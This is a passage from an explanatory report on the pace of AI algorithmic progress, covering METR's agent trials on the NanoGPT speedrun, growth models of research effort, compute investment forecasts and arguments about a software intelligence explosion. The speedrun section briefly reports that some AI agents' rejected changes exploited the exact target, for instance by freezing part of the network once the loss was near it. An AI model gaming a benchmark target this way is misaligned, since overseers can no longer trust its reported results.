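where A is efficiency, R is research effort and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If doubling A leaves the cost of the next 1% unchanged, then 2^β = 1 and β is zero. In most industries improvements do get harder to find, and METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

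The evidence that the effort per record stayed constant is also weak. The two contributors had that impression, but the rest of the evidence is the AI model's estimates, which barely match what people reported. For one record that took 40 hours, the AI model estimated about 7. Estimates this inaccurate could easily miss a gradual rise in effort.

### The expenditure horizon

METR used the $2,500 figure to compare people with AI agents, which write code and run experiments on their own. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget that would produce the same improvement whether spent on the agent or on human labour. The agent is more cost-effective than people below that budget and less cost-effective above it.

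Six models each made one attempt at the test, starting from record 78, an 85.56-second training run from March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments with 32 H100 chips. Training results vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest and achieved a final speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came next, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%. Spending $10,000 on human labour would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

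Agents using older models stopped finding improvements almost at once. Those using newer models kept finding them after spending thousands of dollars, but each doubling of spending added about the same gain, so each extra dollar bought less. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the runs cheaper without raising the final speed-up much.

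The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best agents, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". Some rejected changes exploited the exact target, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

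The length of the horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labour:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speed-ups of 1% to 1.5% do not depend on this assumption and are the more reliable result. Even the order of the two models changes in the first row, and one run per model is too few to rank them.

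The agents may have been at a disadvantage because other AI agents had already contributed to the code they started from. They would have had an advantage if they had memorized later records. METR discarded some runs that started from a 2024 record because the models appeared to have done this, but there was no sign of it for records after number 78. The study did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone.

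Four official records up to April 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but they did not look very different from other recent records.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation of why agents can beat people on a small budget and still not replace them. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, while agents can reach only the lower ones but pick them faster for the same money. The share of apples left on the tree is

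λ · e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds the remaining apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose there are 100 apples, agents can reach 40 of them, and agents find those five times as fast as people do. If r_H is 1 per $10,000 (a number chosen only for illustration), the results are as follows.

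| Spending | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 16 | 10 |
| $4,400 | 36 | 36 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

The expenditure horizon here is $4,400. Spending a second $10,000 on agents yields almost nothing, so two runs of an agent can't do the work of two people.

A company should switch to people well before the horizon, as soon as another dollar spent on them would pick as many apples as a dollar spent on agents. In this example that happens at about $2,000, when the agents have picked 25 apples that would have cost about $2,900 in human labour. After the switch, people remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before, so the agents cause a one-time jump in progress but don't raise its later growth rate. In most models of AI research, AI instead either makes researchers faster or adds researchers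 as good as people, and both imply a lasting acceleration.

METR's results fit the model fairly well, as does a larger gain by an agent that Karpathy ran on his own small language model, which had probably been optimized less than the contest's records. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days, kept about 20, and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11%. From a loose reading of such cases, Cunningham and Shetty thought agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on an optimization problem. METR's longest horizon is shorter, at $3,300, which pays for only 22 hours of professional work.

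The model has little predictive power by itself, because it defines a low apple as one that an agent can reach. It also leaves out the possibility that each human discovery creates new, easier improvements for agents to find.

### What stronger models might change

A stronger model can reach higher, so each new generation of agents should bring another jump. If companies release models often enough, the jumps may look like steady progress. The jumps could sustain themselves if agents improve the methods used to train their successors. In Cunningham and Shetty's simplest version, each additional apple picked raises the next generation's reach by b. Raising today's reach by a small amount δ yields f(λ) · δ more apples, where f(λ) is the density of apples at that height. Those apples raise the next generation's reach by b · f(λ) · δ, so progress sustains itself if b · f(λ) is greater than 1.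 Nobody has measured b or f(λ).

A third track of the contest gives better evidence on whether reach is rising. It allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports about 10,000 runs on this track by agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Opus needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record it was trying to beat. But both agents relied on methods that people had recently published, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

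The company later tested 18 models on the same track without internet access, in 153 runs. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, it compared them by how much of the gap they closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the best human claim of 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 39%, Opus 5 54% and Claude Fable 5 82%. Fable 5 closed about 41% on the first day and about the same amount over nearly eight more days.

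The best models mostly tried the same ideas as the others but tested them more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results and removed changes that had stopped helping. No model found a fundamentally new method. All of them started well behind the human record, so they could succeed by rediscovering known improvements. Newer models may have learned some of these improvements in training. METR's agents had a harder task because they started close to the record.

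According to a social media post by Wang (2026), AI-driven work by a group called Recursive_SI cut the main track's record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. This 3% improvement is twice what Opus 4.8 achieved in METR's test, but calculating an expenditure horizon would also require knowing how much the work cost and how much humans helped.

Agents may do better or worse in other parts of AI development than in the contest. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer easy improvements in large-scale pre-training, where testing an idea is slow and expensive, than in the design of prompts and software tools around a finished model. A contest run takes less than two minutes, so agents can test far more ideas there than in a large training run. If agents improve only some parts of the process, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" that ends when the other parts account for most of the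 compute. For example, if two parts each take half the compute, eliminating one only doubles overall efficiency.

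## What happens to the rate when investment grows more slowly

All the growth rates measured so far come from years in which AI companies hired quickly and bought far more chips each year than the year before. Economists estimate the effect of slower growth in these inputs with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to language models.

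### The Jones model

The model has a single equation:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the efficiency that research adds per year. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort raises dA/dt at any one time. It is probably below 1, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles dA/dt. The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find, as it does in METR's equation for the speedrun. METR's equation is the special case where λ is 1.

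Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = R^λ · A^(−β). This stays constant only if R^λ grows as fast as A^β. In log points a year, that means λ · g_R = β · g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The steady rate of algorithmic progress is therefore

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r.

This formula includes the growth of research effort but not its level, so a constant doubling time requires effort that keeps growing. If a company triples its research effort once and then holds it constant, progress speeds up for a while, then slows towards zero as further improvements get harder to find.

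This result requires β to be above zero. METR's figures for 15 months of the speedrun contest suggested a β close to zero, in which case constant effort would give constant progress and growing effort would give accelerating progress. With λ at 0.5 and effort tripling every year, the growth rate of efficiency would rise 1.7-fold a year, or more than 200-fold in a decade. The historical estimates are noisy, but not noisy enough to hide a change that large. Improvements must therefore have become harder to find across the field as a whole, even if they did not in the speedrun.

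Other industries show the same pattern. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked at a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while output per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s.

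r can still be high when productivity falls. Chip density doubled every two years, which is 41% a year, while research effort grew 18-fold over about 45 years, which is less than 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second, in log points, gives an r of about 5 for chip density. Ideas got much harder to find, but modest growth in effort was enough to compensate.

### How fast research effort has grown

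AI companies have increased their research effort far faster than chip makers did. Epoch AI estimates that staff at leading developers grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. These figures count all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues use an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.6x a year for OpenAI.

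The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year. Companies don't publish how much of their computing power goes to research, but OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other runs outside final training. That proportion seems fairly typical, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ones for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of fully open models.

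Research inference compute is growing much faster, but from a small base. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, too little to have affected historical growth rates much.

To combine the inputs, Cunningham and colleagues weight each one's growth rate by its share of research spending:

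g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L stands for human researchers, E for experiment compute and K for research inference compute, and each S is that input's share of spending. The weights are spending shares because a company that minimises its costs will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If salaries are a third of the budget, 1% more researchers raises research effort by a third of a per cent. The weights will be wrong if the company misjudges what its inputs are worth.

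Nobody outside the companies knows the shares of staff and compute in research effort. An earlier study found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff have a weight of one third and compute has the rest, staff growth of 2x to 3x a year gives effort growth of 2.8x to 3.2x. The shares hardly affect this result because staff and compute grew at similar rates.

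### Why r comes out at about 1

Cunningham and colleagues use growth rates of 3x a year for efficiency, from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and about 3x a year for research effort. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The value of r changes in proportion to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho's best guess of 10x a year would raise r to 2.1, and the 2.1x a year from the MIT retraining experiments would lower it to about 0.7. The weights on labour and compute also matter if staff grew much more slowly than compute. With the 1.6x figure for OpenAI's staff and the two-thirds weight on labour that Ho and Whitfill estimated for the company, effort grew only about 2x a year and r rises to about 1.5.

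Ho and Whitfill's own estimate of r for OpenAI is 0.95. This supports a value near 1, but not very strongly, because all of these calculations use much the same history.

A deeper problem with estimating r from two growth rates is that efficiency and effort both rose fairly steadily, and any two steady trends have a ratio, whether or not one causes the other. If some of the measured progress came from larger training runs making better use of old methods, as the MIT experiments suggest, the calculation wrongly counts it as a result of research. The formula is also exact only while the rate of progress is constant. Cunningham and colleagues think the historical trend is smooth enough to make using it reasonable, but they don't expect the formula to hold if AI starts to speed up research substantially.

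### How a slowdown would unfold

Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and that effort and efficiency have both been growing 3x a year. Growth in effort then suddenly drops to 1.5x a year. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so effort would grow at about this slower rate if companies kept their spending on new chips flat and their research staff grew 1.5x a year.

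On the first day, nothing changes. The companies still have all their researchers and chips, and the next improvement is no harder to find than it was the day before. But efficiency is still growing at 3x a year, which makes further improvements harder to find faster than the extra effort can offset. The rate of progress therefore falls gradually. It follows

dg_A/dt = g_A · (λ · g_R − β · g_A)

which comes from differentiating the logarithm of the growth rate. The table gives the solution for this case and two others.

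| Years after the change | Effort grows 1.5x a year (λ = β = 0.5) | Effort grows 1.5x a year (λ = β = 1) | Effort stops growing (λ = β = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0x a year | 3.0x a year | 3.0x a year |
| 1 | 2.3x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 2 | 2.0x | 1.76x | 1.7x |
| 4 | 1.76x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10 | 1.56x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| In the end | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1x (no growth) |

In the first case, the doubling time lengthens from 7.6 months to 12 months after two years, 15 months after four years, and eventually 20.5 months. Efficiency rises about 19-fold in the first four years. It would rise 81-fold without the slowdown, and fivefold if the rate fell to 1.5x a year immediately.

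The value of r alone doesn't determine how long the slowdown takes. In the second column, both exponents are twice as large, so r is still 1, but the slowdown happens twice as fast. Estimates from two steady growth rates can give only the ratio of λ to β, so even if we knew r exactly, we couldn't tell from it whether progress would slow over two years or four.

If r were higher, progress would be much faster after the slowdown. Suppose efficiency had been growing 10x a year instead of 3x, with the same growth in effort and the same λ. The rate would fall to 4.3x after two years, 3.3x after four and eventually 2.3x. In log points, this is a fall of about 63%, the same as before, because r doesn't affect the proportional fall caused by a cut in investment growth.

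The lag also makes the model hard to test. Growth in new chip capacity slowed sharply after 2023, yet the best ECI score began to rise faster in 2024. This doesn't refute the Jones model, because reasoning training gave a large one-off gain in those years and worldwide chip sales are a poor measure of research effort. But it shows that a slowdown in one input can easily take a year or two to appear in the capability data.

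### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues use the Jones model to estimate how far slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They make a strong assumption, that experiment compute is the only research input that matters:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

This model assumes that more researchers, whether people or AI systems, would add nothing to algorithmic progress, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration from the start. The modellers chose this assumption because they find it plausible and it keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that others would contest it.

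Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which depends on effective compute in the model. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, efficiency eventually grows at r · g, and

growth of time horizon = elasticity · (1 + r) · g

If the elasticity and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. With the elasticity of 0.45 described earlier, this implies an r of about 1.2, close to the value obtained from staff and chips.

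If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for language models that share a recipe, with the same slope for every recipe. Whitfill and colleagues tested this prediction with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which together cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same text for every size of Llama. The largest models fell slightly below the line.

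This test covers only half of the model. It supports a steady relationship between training compute and time horizon, but because every comparison holds the recipe fixed, it can't show whether finding better recipes depends on experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models would predict the same straight line.

For the forecast, they estimated OpenAI's research and training compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how heavily it used them. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that chips would keep improving at the past rate. On these projections, compute keeps growing at about its old pace until 2028 and then grows more slowly. They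 assumed that after 2030 it would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate.

The model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend would imply. It predicts a seven-year delay for 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls after 2028.

The forecast could be too optimistic. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for the weaker results of the largest Llama and Qwen models, extra compute became less valuable as training runs grew, and a 50% success rate on week-long tasks came seven years late instead of two. The two versions differ only in how they treat a slight bend in the data from two model families, so the dates are sensitive to that choice.

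Other objections suggest shorter delays. Human researchers surely contribute something, and Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model in an appendix, with two-thirds of the weight on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which they consider a minor change. The change is small because training compute also raises the time horizon directly. Adding researchers matters more for algorithmic efficiency alone, whose growth would fall by less than a third on the same numbers.

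Whitfill and colleagues also leave out the lag shown in the table above. They argue that progress settles at its new rate within months because compute has been growing quickly. Near the new rate, half of the remaining gap closes in ln 2 / (λ · g_R) years, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. At past growth rates, this is about seven months if λ is 1 and 14 months if λ is 0.5. But the adjustment takes longer when effort grows more slowly. If effort grows 1.5x a year and λ is 0.5, closing half the gap takes 3.4 years. The forecast therefore probably makes algorithmic progress slow down too early.

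Another weakness is that the spending projections come from one company at one time, and companies often revise such plans. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028. The proportional link between compute and progress is more useful than the dates, because anyone can apply it to newer spending plans.

### Whether investment will slow

The available figures grow at quite different rates.

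| Quantity | Growth a year |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x |
| Computing power of all AI chips in use | 3.3x |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3x |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x |

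All the figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which provides most of the public data on the subject, so there is no independent check on them. The power figure is converted from the finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that the record for a single site has doubled every 10 months.

The total stock of chips grew 3.3x a year, but sales are growing only 2.5x a year, so growth of the stock will have to slow. If sales continue at that pace, it will fall to about 2.6x a year within two years. If r is 1 and research effort grows in line with the stock, algorithmic progress would eventually slow from 3x to about 2.5x a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 7.6 to 9 months. This change is well within the uncertainty of every estimate of the present rate.

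Spending is growing more slowly than computing power. Dividing the 2.5x growth in chip sales by the 1.49x gain in performance per dollar implies that companies spend about 1.7x as much on AI chips each year. Epoch AI reports that sales may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

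Compute for experiments could grow more slowly than total compute if training runs take a rising share. Training runs have grown 5x a year, while chip sales have grown about 2.5x. If a company used 10% of its research compute for final training runs and both trends continued, that share would double every year and reach 80% after three years. Over that period, compute for experiments would grow only about 1.5x a year. Companies are unlikely to let this happen, because they would be giving up future progress for one large model. Training runs will therefore probably have to grow more slowly than 5x a year.

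Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that training compute can keep growing until 2030. According to the report, a leading training run uses only about 2.5% of the world's AI chips while it is under way, which leaves plenty of room for larger runs worldwide, though much less within any one company. Epoch AI expects the chips and buildings for the largest runs of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of current US GDP. It considers falling investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

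Slower growth in compute can be partly foreseen, because a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes roughly two years to build. The largest today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Companies have already committed much of the money for the next two years, so the growth of compute would probably fall sharply before 2028 only if they cancelled projects as well as stopped starting new ones.

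Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that $85 billion worth of projects had been cancelled over three years. That three-year total is less than half the expected cost of a single leading cluster in 2030.

Financing becomes a harder limit after 2030. If the cost of the largest cluster grew 3.5x a year from 1% of American GDP, it would pass 10% in less than two years. The AI industry couldn't sustain that growth unless AI was already producing enormous revenue. Current figures therefore suggest a mild slowdown in research effort over the next few years, and a much larger one in the early 2030s if AI's economic value doesn't grow with its cost.

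### From efficiency to revenue and back to investment

Investment causes algorithmic progress, but better algorithms also change how much companies want to invest, and it isn't obvious whether they raise or lower it. A developer that can train the same model with a third of the chips could buy fewer chips.

Many commentators expected demand for compute to fall after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can increase total demand for it. An article Epoch AI published soon afterwards supports Nadella's conclusion but not his analogy. Most studies of modern energy use find that greater efficiency reduces consumption, so the paradox isn't a general law.

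The article argues that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between AI and everything else people buy. If σ is constant and algorithmic progress cuts the price of AI to a third, spending on AI relative to other goods is multiplied by 3^(σ−1). This relative spending rises by about 70% if σ is 1.5 and falls by about 40% if σ is 0.5.

There are two reasons to expect σ to be above 1 for AI at present. Cheaper AI can replace other inputs, especially human labour, so customers buy more of it. Better algorithms also make very large training runs more worthwhile, because each run produces a better model. The second effect depends on the type of improvement. DeepSeek's changes to network design should also work in larger models, whereas distillation mostly helps others catch up and gives the leader little reason to spend more.

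Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a decade of rapid algorithmic progress. This shows that efficiency gains did not stop spending from growing, but it doesn't show that they caused the growth. Investors could have been responding to the results of larger training runs, and spending might have grown even if algorithmic progress had been slower.

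The history of ordinary computing is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000, then fell, and was about 0.6% when the article appeared. Once most people and offices had the computers they needed, cheaper computing mainly saved money. Spending on AI could follow the same path if AI stays at the level of a good chatbot. If AI can replace most human labour, the limit on spending is far higher, because wages make up about 60% of American GDP, a hundred times the spending on computing hardware.

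*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) formally models the link from economic output to research spending. In the model, several research sectors make one another more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that assumed full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors, output became infinite within six years. This is not a literal forecast, but it illustrates that automating a little research outside software can matter a lot, because the loops reinforce one another.

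Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, and they apply only after AI has automated the research.

Public data allow a rough check on how strong the spending loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. Revenue has grown about 3x a year while the best ECI score rose 14 points a year, so each 4.5-point gain has come with about 1.4 times as much revenue. For the loop to accelerate progress by itself, doubling compute would have to more than double revenue, which means an elasticity of revenue to compute above 1. These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.5.

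Extra revenue also pays for experiments, which raise algorithmic efficiency. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if r is 1 and compute is two-thirds of research costs, including this effect raises the combined strength to about 0.85. If r is 2.1, as the 10x estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the combined strength is about 1.2 and the loop sustains itself, even without counting research by AI systems. The uncertainty about the past rate is therefore large enough to change whether the loop sustains itself.

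Both totals are probably too high. They are calculated as if better models caused all revenue growth, although some of it came from customers who were slow to adopt existing models. They also depend on chip makers being able to supply whatever the companies can afford.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investors currently finance most of the leading companies' spending because they expect much higher revenue later. This lets research effort grow faster than sales would allow, but if investors lost confidence, investment could grow more slowly even while algorithms and revenue were still improving.

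## Can AI labour replace researchers and experiments?

If companies hire researchers more slowly, AI systems could do some of the work instead. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers stops hiring and runs AI systems that do as much research as another 1,000 people. If better software triples each chip's research output every year, the same chips will do the work of 9,000 people after two years. Total research labour will have grown fivefold, from the equivalent of 2,000 researchers to 10,000.

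Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write total labour as

L = H + A · K / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K is research inference compute, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs at the start. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to its starting level. Strictly, A should be inference efficiency, but most models treat training and inference efficiency as growing together.

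Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's current chips could run enough of them to do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers.

Two things could stop AI labour from speeding up algorithmic progress. AI may still be unable to do some necessary tasks, which would leave people as the scarce input. Human and AI researchers also both need experiments, which take compute.

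### How easily labour replaces experiments

Economists usually approach this question with a constant-elasticity production function, which combines labour L and experiment compute E into research effort R:

R = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ = 1, the formula reduces to R = E^γ · L^(1−γ).

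The table gives the rise in research effort when the two weights are equal and labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour up 10x | Labour up 100x | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/E + 0.5/L). As L grows, the second term approaches zero and R approaches twice its starting value. Extra researchers add almost nothing at that point because they are waiting for experiments.

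The ceiling on research speed rises steeply as σ approaches 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, Tom Davidson puts the ceiling at about 30x if σ is about 0.83, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A σ slightly below 1 would therefore not rule out a dramatic acceleration.

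If AI can do all research and the company's chips stay fixed, labour grows in proportion to A. To work out whether the acceleration could sustain itself, Whitfill and Wu combine this relationship with the Jones model and derive three cases.

| σ | What research effort eventually does | Progress keeps accelerating if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1 | grows in proportion to A | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) | (1 − γ) · r > 1 |
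| Below 1 | reaches a ceiling | β < 0 |

The last condition means improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, the company shifts towards chips, and the size of the shift reveals how easily one replaces the other:

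ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is pay per employee and p is the price of compute. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Pay figures came from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used chip rental rates for the price of compute.

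In this version, σ is 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. Labour and compute therefore look like good substitutes.

The second version accounts for the growth of the models themselves. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. Researchers may be able to learn from runs a thousandth of full size, which multiplies that number by a thousand but doesn't change the estimate of σ if the fraction stays constant. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically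 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

Whitfill and Wu ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In one, calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which matters because a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave about 1.5, with a standard error of nearly 0.7.

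The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Companies don't publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the study's two estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

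The constant-ratio assumption is a bigger problem in the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount varied. The result also conflicts with the assumption. If the number of experiments stayed constant and researchers could not replace any of them, companies would have had little reason to hire more researchers, yet headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 2x to 3x a year. The result and the assumption can both be right only if researchers became much better at learning from small runs.

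Whitfill and Wu later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. It cites the quality of the data and the fact that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, which is where the two versions differ. It proposes that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

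### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Many researchers call self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips a "software intelligence explosion". In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that fully automating AI research could lead to one. They compared growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs in several fields, and Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4. If labour is the only input that matters, full automation makes research effort grow in proportion to efficiency, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

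If λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, the time needed for ten doublings depends heavily on r. If r is 2, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and ten take 31 months. If r is 1, each doubling takes six months, and ten take 60 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and ten take 37 years.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates the process in more detail. Besides r, its main inputs are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the loss from many researchers working in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. It gives about a 20% chance that more than ten years of AI progress would happen in less than one year. According to Tadepalli, its central value for r is 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6)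 and comes from computer vision rather than language models.

Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many experiments on models of a given capability. The effective supply of experiments then grows with labour, and research effort has no ceiling even if σ is low.

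Past experience gives another reason to doubt a very low σ. Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now, but algorithmic progress has continued.

Both arguments are much weaker if experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. An efficiency gain reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but a developer will normally use the same gain to train a better model, and testing ideas for that model takes as much compute as before. In the formula for the number of near-frontier experiments, efficiency multiplies both research compute and training compute, so it cancels out. A developer could avoid this by no longer training more capable models and using the saved compute for experiments. Progress would then consist of models that match today's capability with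 less compute, at least for a time.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson identifies the central disagreement as whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. The evidence is mixed. Researchers working only with small models would have undervalued the largest gains in the MIT experiments, but the Muon optimizer went from the NanoGPT speedrun to use in very large models.

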